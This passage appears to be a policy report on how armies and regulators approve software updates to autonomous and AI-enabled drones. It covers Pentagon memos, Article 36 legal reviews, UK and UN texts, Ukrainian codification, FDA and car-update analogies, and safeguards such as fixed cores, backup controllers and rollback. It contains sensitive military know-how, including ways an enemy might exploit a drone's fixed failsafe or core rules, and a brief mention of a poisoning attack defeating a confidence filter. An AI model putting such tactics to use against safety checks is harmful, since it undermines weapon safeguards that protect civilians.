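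This would suit a new frequency table, since a program can run the same radio tests on every version. It would help less with a new class of target, because somebody must first collect realistic pictures of the new targets and of the civilian objects that resemble them. The instruction presumably leaves the senior review in place, because it comes from the Pentagon's chief information officer, and a more senior official, a deputy secretary of defence, approved Directive 3000.09.

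Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction also requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. These records would help investigators trace a fault that a programming tool introduced.

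In a memo of 28 September on defences against drones, Hegseth ordered officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He also ordered a single process for granting authority to operate, the permission that software needs before it runs on military systems. For tested and validated systems, approval should take days or weeks instead of months. Vincent does not make clear whether a system still counts as tested after an update.

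A corrected version of the guidance followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

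Recording delays makes sense because, in the simple model, a slow review can lose more drones than it saves. But officials go on record as soon as they delay an update, and may hear nothing about a faulty one they approved until it fails. Unless the Pentagon records harm from bad updates just as carefully, officials will have a reason to approve updates they have doubts about. The memos affect the senior review itself less, since many base defences and jammers are already exempt from it.

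The Pentagon is also reorganising the offices that buy and use these weapons. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put one manager in charge of all uncrewed and autonomous programmes. A single manager could apply the same standard to updates across many weapons. However, this manager is under pressure to deliver weapons quickly and reports directly to the deputy secretary, who can waive the senior review. The manager is not among the four officials who may request a waiver. In the autumn Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo has now set near-term deadlines for it.

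### The argument over faster approval

People who want faster approval mainly point to what other countries are doing. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and claims that competitors are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Rounds told NOTUS that American policy has to account for what adversaries will bring to the battlefield. Ukraine's experience supports at least part of this case, since a drone that cannot get through jamming is of little use, however carefully officials have reviewed it.

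Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will change its policy without thinking through the consequences. He told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, also a Democrat, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". These objections concern autonomous weapons more than fast updates. They have little bearing on a new frequency table but matter much more for an update that adds a class of target or removes the need for a pilot to choose one.

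Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require an operator to approve each attack. A Pentagon official trying to reassure critics wrongly told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Allen had corrected the same mistake in 2022.

Wood and Hamilton object that even without bureaucracy, testing a retrained model can take longer than producing the next one, and that small changes to the training data can alter the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to find. They add that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly. If they are right, removing signatures will save less time than its supporters expect, because the tests will still take as long.

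They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could choose to consult them during development. An adviser might notice early that a new training set had changed the intended targets, before engineers built several more versions on top of it. This would probably prevent some late and expensive corrections. It would not make the tests faster, and the advisers might become too sympathetic to the companies they worked with.

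Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about another revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military has less incentive to prevent rare attacks on civilians than faults that lose battles, because such attacks may not affect the outcome of a battle and commanders may not learn about them for some time. Horowitz also thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

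The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would do some of this. A Senate panel had approved the draft's rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it does not define that phrase. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. With regular incident reports, Congress could begin to see whether faster approval was leading to more mistakes, provided each report identified the software version involved.

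## Legal review of changed weapons in other states and under international law

Pentagon policy requires American lawyers to review new weapons. Most other countries have a treaty duty to conduct such reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state cannot field a weapon if every use would be unlawful, but if only some uses would be, it can field the weapon with conditions, such as keeping a drone away from towns.

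More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain and Ukraine. The United States and Israel are not, although both review new weapons anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. Each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, so outsiders can't tell how often it has reviewed an update. Some governments wanted an international body to judge them instead, but the idea won little support when the protocol was drafted, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*.

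### When a change makes a weapon new

The protocol does not define "new", and the International Committee of the Red Cross reads the word broadly. According to its 2006 guide, which Buchan quotes, Article 36 covers "an existing weapon that is modified in a way that alters its function". That description would leave out most changes of radio frequency, because the drone still does the same job. But the guide also covers any weapon modified after its review, which, read literally, includes every firmware release.

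Britain took a similarly broad view in 2016, when its defence ministry said that "any change" in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, calls for a new review only after "significant changes", and Buchan agrees. In his view, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if programmers enable it to pursue attackers into theirs, but an AI-enabled drone does not need one if engineers make it lighter to save fuel.

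Retraining falls between these examples. Engineers may want the drone to do the same job, but negative flips can change what it recognises as a target.

A legal review of a drone almost certainly has to cover its vision model. Buchan argues that software is part of a weapon if it is critical to an attack, and the Netherlands and Switzerland take a similar view of a missile's targeting sensor. An update could also create a new method of warfare. Buchan counts attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method, so software that let approved drones attack as a swarm might need a review even if their vision models stayed the same. He also thinks a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon has not changed.

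### Three positions, tested on a drone retrained every month

Engineers might retrain an autonomous drone's vision model every month on new footage after the drone has passed a legal review for attacks on armoured vehicles.

The strictest position is that learning after approval should not be able to change how a weapon selects targets. Reviews rely on tests, and a system that learns in service can develop behaviour that did not appear in them. Buchan cites commentators who call such systems "unpredictable by design". States have come close to this position in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

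This would stop the drone from learning new targets in flight, but it would not affect the monthly retraining, because people choose the footage and install the model. Twelve releases could change the drone as much as a year of online learning would, but each release is a fixed version that somebody can test first. The draft's term "mission parameters" might mean only the area, duration and types of target, and not the millions of numbers inside a vision model. States could also disagree about whether a human had intervened if a server retrained and installed the models automatically while an officer clicked "approve".

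Buchan argues that lawyers should review each material change, with materiality judged case by case. He rejects continuous review because Article 36 covers only what is new. The drone with monthly updates would need a new review when engineers added pickup trucks to its targets, but probably not in most other months.

Small monthly changes could add up to a material one without any single change looking material enough to require review under this rule. Engineers would have to compare each version with the one that lawyers reviewed, rather than with the previous month's. They would also have to test every version to see whether the change was material, so Buchan's rule reduces legal work more than testing. The rule works least well for a drone that learns in flight, because the drone could change materially without anyone deciding to change it.

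Supporters of continuous review want lawyers involved from the first design until the weapon leaves service. Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews adopts this approach for autonomous weapons, and Buchan names Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023) among the scholars who have suggested it. The main reason, given in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, is that many problems with military AI will appear only after a failure has harmed people, so a single review before fielding would miss them.

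If a drone were retrained every month, a legal adviser would see the test results for each version as engineers produced them, and could object before anyone installed it. But a state that retrained 30 kinds of weapon every month would have 360 versions a year to review, more than one every working day, and its advisers would probably end up relying on the engineers' summaries. They would also need to understand what they were reading. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* lists technical training for military lawyers as good practice, along with starting reviews as early as possible.

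A state could combine parts of all three. It could forbid learning in flight for target selection, test every monthly version against the reviewed one, and ask lawyers to review the weapon again when the difference was large. This seems more workable than a full legal review every month, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a large difference.

Reviews could also happen closer to the front. Article 36 does not require a standing committee, so Buchan thinks a battlefield commander could conduct a review with a legal adviser. That might suit a new frequency table, but he doubts that it would suit complex AI, because a commander may lack the technical knowledge and access to the engineers.

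### British policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) has stricter rules for testing changes than for legally reviewing them. When engineers update an AI system, for example with new training data, they must test both its old and new behaviour to check that the update worked and that the model has not lost earlier skills or drifted. Operators must take part in testing after retraining, which might help them learn a new version's weak points before they rely on it. The document also requires monitoring of a system's performance and surroundings once it is in service.

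British engineers would therefore have to repeat these tests twelve times a year for the drone that is updated monthly. The policy requires projects to take legal advice at the start and at "any relevant stages", but its legal section does not specify which changes make a stage relevant. The ministry's 2016 statement fills part of this gap. Retraining the drone to recognise a new type of vehicle would change its capability and so require further review, but retraining that only kept it working over snow is harder to classify.

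JSP 936 does not forbid online learning. If a system is meant to learn in use, its planners "should" set out how they will control the learning and keep confidence in the results. The policy uses "should" for good practice rather than requirements. A separate rule requires procedures to ensure that any AI intended for modification keeps behaving acceptably, and another forbids adopting AI when doubts about its assurance are too great. A project that let a drone learn new targets in flight would have difficulty meeting both rules.

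British practice may fall short of this. The cover note calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. The policy also warns that continuous software release can cause problems for systems people have to depend on, because developers start writing the next version before testers have finished with the last.

### The UN expert group's text

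The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS also covers changes that people make, and calls for states to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This is close to Buchan's rule but gives engineers something more definite to measure. A complete rewrite of the battery software probably would not need a review, but a one-line change could if it altered which vehicles the drone attacked.

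The clause covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Most FPV drones with a vision lock would therefore fall outside it, although Article 36 still applies to them.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further version of the group's text from June 2026 and two drafts of the final report, so the adopted wording may differ. The group adopted the report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The July draft still contained duties that last for a weapon's whole life. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed its requirements for tests in realistic and variable conditions and for targeting functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. A weapon that changed its own targeting in flight would have difficulty meeting those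 requirements.

None of this binds states yet. In its *Box IV* (2026) statement, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for the section that includes the review of modifications to become part of a binding treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it could accept the report only on the understanding that its elements created no new legal obligations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November a conference of the existing treaty's members failed to open treaty negotiations because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

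### How Ukraine approves drones

Ukraine approves new military equipment through a procedure called codification. The Ministry of Defence's *Codification of military equipment samples* lists five documents that a manufacturer submits: a description of the product and its performance, a test programme, a test report that confirms each declared characteristic, draft technical conditions (the specification the product must meet), and proof that working design documents exist.

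Ukraine's government has changed the rules repeatedly. A resolution of December 2024 revised the procedure for Ukrainian-made drones and electronic warfare equipment (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *For the attention of manufacturers of weapons and military equipment*). These are probably the rules that OSW blamed for lengthening procurement. In March 2026 the government dropped the requirement that the state first confirm an urgent need for a product (Sayenko Kharenko, *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*).

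It is unclear whether a software change reopens codification. The ministry has a procedure for changes to the technical conditions, which suggests that approval depends on what the manufacturer declared. If the manufacturer declared a range of control frequencies, firmware that exceeded it might require new paperwork. A retrained vision model might not, unless the manufacturer had declared how accurately the drone recognised targets. In practice, workshops such as Manuti's install different firmware after delivery, so drones often fly with software the ministry did not approve.

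Codification also has a different purpose from an Article 36 review. The test report shows that a drone does what its maker declares, but none of the five documents is a legal assessment. Ukraine may conduct legal reviews separately and keep them secret, as other states do.

Ukraine's main published safeguard governs how crews use a drone, whatever software it runs. The defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The article also reports that Ukraine has no official framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. It cites a drone engineer's account of ten quadcopters that attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no link to an operator.

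An update that removed the human check would break the ministry's rule, whether or not it reopened codification. If the check stays, the operator may catch some of a retrained model's new mistakes. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human checks work well, because operators are under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority.

### Unfinished software and precautions in attack

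Article 36 requires states to review a new weapon during its study, development, acquisition or adoption. These stages suit a weapon that engineers finish before soldiers receive it, but a drone that gets new software every month is in service and in development at the same time. A lawyer could argue that each retraining counts as "development" under the article. The article covers only new weapons, however, which leaves the question of how much a drone must change to count as new.

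One reply is that the law on attacks still applies where weapons reviews are missing. The UN draft restates that forces may use autonomous weapons only in line with the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Commanders must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means that limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These duties apply to every attack and every version of the software, including in the many countries that are not known to review weapons.

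The reply is correct, but these duties depend on what commanders know about the drones they send. Buchan sees the review partly as a way to tell commanders how to use a complex weapon lawfully. If the last review covered January's model and the drones now run June's, a commander may send them down a road used by ambulances without knowing that the newer model misclassifies ambulances as military lorries. At a minimum, the army would have to tell commanders with each release which mistakes had become more common.

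## Approving changes in advance and keeping them within limits

The main proposal for combining fast updates with official review is to approve the process that produces the updates. Officials would examine this process before the first release, then conduct another review only if an update exceeded limits they had set in advance.

Allen's 2022 CSIS article proposes a version for autonomous weapons in which the senior review would judge how engineers produce new training data and test whether an update is reliable. An autonomous drone updated every fortnight would then need two reviews at the start, plus more for any update with a feature that officials had listed in advance, instead of 52 a year. The drawback is that officials would rely on tests they had approved before the later versions existed. Allen compared his proposal to how regulators handle car software, and American medical regulators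 have since published a more detailed version of the idea.

### Medical devices

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device in the United States normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let it skip this step if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA approved along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain, and the 2025 reissue describes the same three.

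The plan starts with a list of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, which should be short and specific. A protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks fixed beforehand, and release it. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original and the latest version, which would catch slow drift. If a version fails its tests and the plan itself is at fault, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the version. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will stop engineers from learning too much about test data they reuse. An army that tested 26 versions a year on the same pictures would have this problem too.

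The FDA illustrates the limits with a hypothetical monitor that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan for the monitor lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. After one retraining, the manufacturer finds that the monitor can also predict instability before it starts, but cannot advertise this ability without a new application because the plan contains no tests for it. By the same logic, if an army found that its retrained tank detector could also recognise supply trucks, it would need a new approval before using the detector against them.

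Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. More than half of them were for radiology. The count covers approved plans, so it doesn't show how many manufacturers have released an update under one.

A company that makes diagnostic software has published the results of one such update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out.

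Tested on the same 300 patients, version 2 detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0% for version 1, and correctly ruled out 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, but version 2 met the plan's requirement. The two versions gave different results for 10 patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. Version 1 stays in use for patients whose lung capacity is unknown.

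A margin of 10 percentage points would be lenient for a weapon. If a drone's model recognised 80% of tanks, a replacement that recognised 71% could pass a large enough test. Choosing the margin therefore matters as much as deciding to approve changes in advance.

### Cars

Car regulators approve a manufacturer's update process separately from the car. *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), in force since January 2021, requires a certificate for the manufacturer's "software update management system", the procedures it uses to identify, check and deliver updates. A certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the manufacturer at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer complies. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that this approach relies on audits and interviews,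 unlike conventional vehicle regulation.

A car manufacturer must record every update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and whether it passed its tests. It must also work out whether the update affects the car's type approval, the official permission to sell that model. One sign that it does is that earlier test results no longer cover the changed car. The authority must then extend the approval before the update goes out, according to Zastrow (2021), who presented the rules for the carmaker Stellantis. A car should also be able to return to its previous software if an installation fails.

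The manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change matters, as an American military service does with an autonomous weapon. But the manufacturer must keep a record of that judgement for the authority to inspect, while US weapons policy requires no record when officials decide that an earlier approval still covers an update. Armies could adopt the record-keeping requirement at little expense.

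The Regulation's test for changed cars would be harder to copy for weapons, because a retrained vision model can fail on cases that the previous version got right (negative flips), so old results never fully cover it. A certificate valid for three years would also last too long for a weapon updated every fortnight, because it could cover 78 versions.

### What does not carry over to war

The scans used to test Fibresolve were collected between 2005 and 2018, and they were still a reasonable test in 2026 because lung disease does not change to avoid detection. Pictures of Russian vehicles go out of date much faster, partly because crews change their camouflage in response to the drones. An army's plan would therefore need a rule about the age of its test data, for example that a fifth of the pictures must come from the past month. Even those pictures would not show how the enemy responds to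 the new version.

Doctors also usually find out whether a diagnosis was right. In the Fibresolve study, surgeons had taken tissue samples from 284 of the 300 patients. A drone crew may never learn whether it destroyed a tank or a decoy. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices after each update and to explain how they will respond to unexpected failures. To do the same, an army would have to collect evidence of failures deliberately, for example by sending a second drone to film some of the strikes.

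Withholding a failed update also does less harm in medicine, where the old version normally works as well as before. In war, the enemy may already have beaten the old version. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of planned changes, but an army would have to keep its list secret. If the enemy learned which frequencies officials had approved in advance, it could build jammers for all of them.

### A stable core and a trusted backup

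Engineers can limit what an update affects by dividing the software into a stable core and replaceable parts. In an attack drone, the core might control when the warhead arms, hold the boundary of the permitted area and the list of target types, and carry out the operator's command to stop. A replaceable vision model would pass the core a position, a target type and a confidence score. The core would allow an attack only if the type was on the list, the position was inside the boundary and no stop command had arrived.

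When engineers replace the vision model, their earlier tests of the core remain valid as long as the new model cannot alter the core's memory or use so much processing time that the core reacts late. But the core cannot check whether the model has identified an object correctly, so if the model labels an ambulance as a tank, the core will treat it as a tank.

A trusted backup controller guards against bad steering by a learned controller. The backup is a simple, thoroughly tested program, and a monitor decides when it must take over. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary, and the backup can slow it by 5 metres per second every second after a half-second delay. At 20 metres per second, the drone travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch to the backup at least 50 metres before the boundary. At 30 metres per second, it must switch at least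 105 metres before. Engineers can then change the learned controller often, because the guarantee that the drone stays inside the boundary depends only on the monitor, the backup and the drone's brakes and sensors. That guarantee would fail if the enemy gave the drone a false position.

Target recognition has no equivalent backup, because if engineers had a simple program they trusted to recognise tanks, they would not need the learned model. A backup here can only refuse to attack or ask the operator. That is usually safe for a drone hunting tanks, but if the drone is an interceptor, it lets a Shahed through.

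### Silent running, staged release and rollback

In silent running, the new model receives the same live video as the old one, but only the old one guides the drone. The software records where the two disagree, and people check those cases. If the models disagree about 4% of 2,000 vehicles, people check only 80. Silent running will not find mistakes that both models make. It also can't show what would have happened if the new model had steered, because a different turn would have given the camera a different view. If a drone's computer is too small for two models, the army can run the new one on the ground with video from the drone.

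In a staged release, a few drones get the update first. Ten flights have an 89% chance of revealing a fault that appears on 20% of flights, but only about a 10% chance of revealing one that appears on 1%. The main benefit is that a bad version puts only those drones at risk instead of the whole fleet.

Rollback means returning to the previous version of the software. The drone needs to keep a copy of that version, and the army has to approve the copy without letting an enemy install old software with known flaws. Rollback works well when an update breaks something that worked before, but it also restores whatever weakness the update was meant to fix, and it cannot undo an attack drone's strike on the wrong target.

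### Caps on learning

If a system learns in the field, engineers can cap how far it may move from the approved version. For example, they could prevent a sensor that tracks background radio noise from raising its baseline more than 6 decibels above the approved level. An enemy feeding it false readings could not push the baseline past that limit, however long the attack lasted. But if friendly radios raised the real noise by 10 decibels, the sensor might give false alarms until somebody reset it.

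For a neural network, the software can measure the distance between the current parameters, θ, and the approved ones, θ₀. If the distance exceeds a limit r, the software pulls the parameters back to the limit:

θ ← θ₀ + r(θ − θ₀)/‖θ − θ₀‖

A small change in the parameters can still alter many of the model's answers, so engineers should also limit how much its behaviour changes. For example, the drone could reject an adapted model whose answers differed from the approved model's on more than 2% of stored pictures. The FDA similarly suggests that manufacturers of medical devices that update themselves set limits on automatic changes.

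### Monitoring a system that learns

Goodman and colleagues combined several of these methods in their 2023 prototype for Navy deck cameras. The prototype keeps one version of its model in reserve while an active version learns. Several small image classifiers each produce an answer and a set of trust scores, which measure, for example, how closely a picture resembles the training data and how far the leading answer is ahead of the next. A manager program weights the answers by their scores. If the scores fall below set requirements, a monitor can warn users, start retraining or shut the system down.

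Live pictures have no labels, so the monitor cannot measure accuracy directly and relies on trust scores instead. Tests on rotated digits suggest that the scores are useful. One classifier, trained on 80 digits turned by up to 10 degrees, was right every time at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% of the time at 90 to 120. A separate program that had learned to reconstruct familiar pictures made larger errors on unfamiliar ones, which gave the system a warning that did not depend on labels. Confidence also tended to fall with accuracy, and the monitor raised an alarm for the versions that were not adapting well.

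Retraining helped only when the pictures changed slowly, but speed may not have been the reason. The digits in the pictures turned by 10 degrees per step in the "quick" test and by 5 to 20 degrees in the "slow" one, so the two rates overlapped, and the researchers ran each test only three times. They did not test the parts meant to predict failures and certify the system for a period ahead, which officials would most need for advance approval. Trust scores may also fail against a capable enemy, as the confidence filter did against Nguyen and Nguyen's poisoning attack.

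Kapusta and colleagues' 2025 framework sets out the paperwork advance approval would need. Before a system enters service, its developers write down what it must achieve and which risks are unacceptable, gather evidence, and get the responsible people to accept it. They also write a plan to keep that acceptance valid, covering monitoring, requests for changes, retraining, and checks that each system has the correct version. They must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when they discover new risks.

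Allen's proposal would fit into such a plan, but the framework sets no pass marks and does not define what counts as a major change. Kapusta and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge that programmes would need more detail to use the framework. The framework also leaves existing procedures in place, so it would not replace the senior review.

The Fibresolve study from July 2026 is a newer test of advance approval, but it covers one planned update to a system that does not learn during use. No army seems to have published a comparable test on a weapon.

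### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose an army has an autonomous drone approved to attack armoured vehicles, with an operator who can call off an attack. The enemy introduces a new decoy. The army needs 8 days to notice the problem, collect pictures and retrain the target-recognition model. Officials have already approved the three stages below, so the new model needs no further review if it passes them.

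| Stage | What the army does | When it stops the release | Days added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Compares the new, previous and original models on 20,000 stored pictures, including 2,000 of civilian vehicles | The new model misses at least 2 percentage points more tanks than either earlier model, calls more civilian vehicles military, or accepts over 20% of the new decoys | 1 |
| Silent running | Runs the new model on live video while the previous one guides the drones | Only the new model calls a civilian vehicle military, or it makes more than one new mistake for every three it corrects | 3 |
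| Ten-drone release | Gives the new model to ten drones and watches each attack | A drone selects a civilian vehicle, a stop command fails, or two or more drones lose a real target | 2 |

During silent running, the old and new models disagree about 80 vehicles. The new model is right about 64 and wrong about 11, and the other five are unclear. The army counts unclear cases as mistakes, so the new model makes 16 mistakes and 64 corrections, a ratio of one to four. None of the 80 is a civilian vehicle, so the release continues.

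The rule about two lost targets has a 9% chance of wrongly stopping a sound model that loses 5% of real targets, and an 85% chance of stopping a bad model that loses 30%. But a model that loses 10% has a 74% chance of passing, so the army should keep watching the model's performance after the wider release.

The stages raise the response time R from 8 days to 14. If the enemy needs 14 days to find a new countermeasure, exposure rises from 36% to 50%. This example assumes, as before, that the force loses 10 drones per day of exposure and 1,000 per bad update. If 10% of retrained models are bad and the stages catch seven in ten of those, average losses fall from 8.2 drones a day to 6.1. Retraining after a stop would raise the 6.1 figure slightly.

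If fewer than 3% of retrained models were bad to begin with, even perfect checks would cause more drone losses than they prevented. The army might still keep the checks to prevent attacks on civilians, which this calculation leaves out. For a new frequency table, it could skip silent running and save three days.

### Whether a fixed core becomes a weakness

If the core stays the same through every update, anything the enemy has learned about it remains true. In the simple model, a countermeasure against the core has a p of 1, because it survives every update. Something similar has already happened with FPV drones, whose failsafe gave jammers an easy way to bring them down. An enemy that knew a drone's boundary could park its launchers just outside it. If the core refused to attack vehicles marked with a red cross, the enemy might paint red crosses on its trucks, although the laws of war forbid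 this.

These tricks make a drone turn back or hold its fire rather than attack the wrong target. An army can probably accept some aborted attacks from drones that hunt tanks. They are a bigger problem for interceptors, since the enemy could protect a whole wave of Shaheds by using the same trick on each interceptor.

Engineers can make the core less predictable by varying the numbers in its rules while keeping the rules themselves the same. For example, they could test a failsafe with every delay from 2 to 10 seconds, then spread the delays evenly across the fleet. Three seconds of jamming would then set off the failsafe on only about one drone in eight, though ten seconds would set it off on all of them. The core should also rely on things that are hard to fake, such as a signed command from the operator, rather than on a vehicle's markings or a satellite position.

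The army should record how often the core overrides the rest of the software, because a sudden rise could mean that the enemy has found a way to trigger overrides. If so, the army would need to change the core, which requires the full tests and review that the design was supposed to make rare. The army could avoid a long delay by preparing and approving a second core in advance and keeping it off the drones until the enemy starts to exploit the first. This would roughly double the work of testing and reviewing the core, and the second core would help only if it did not share the first one's weakness.
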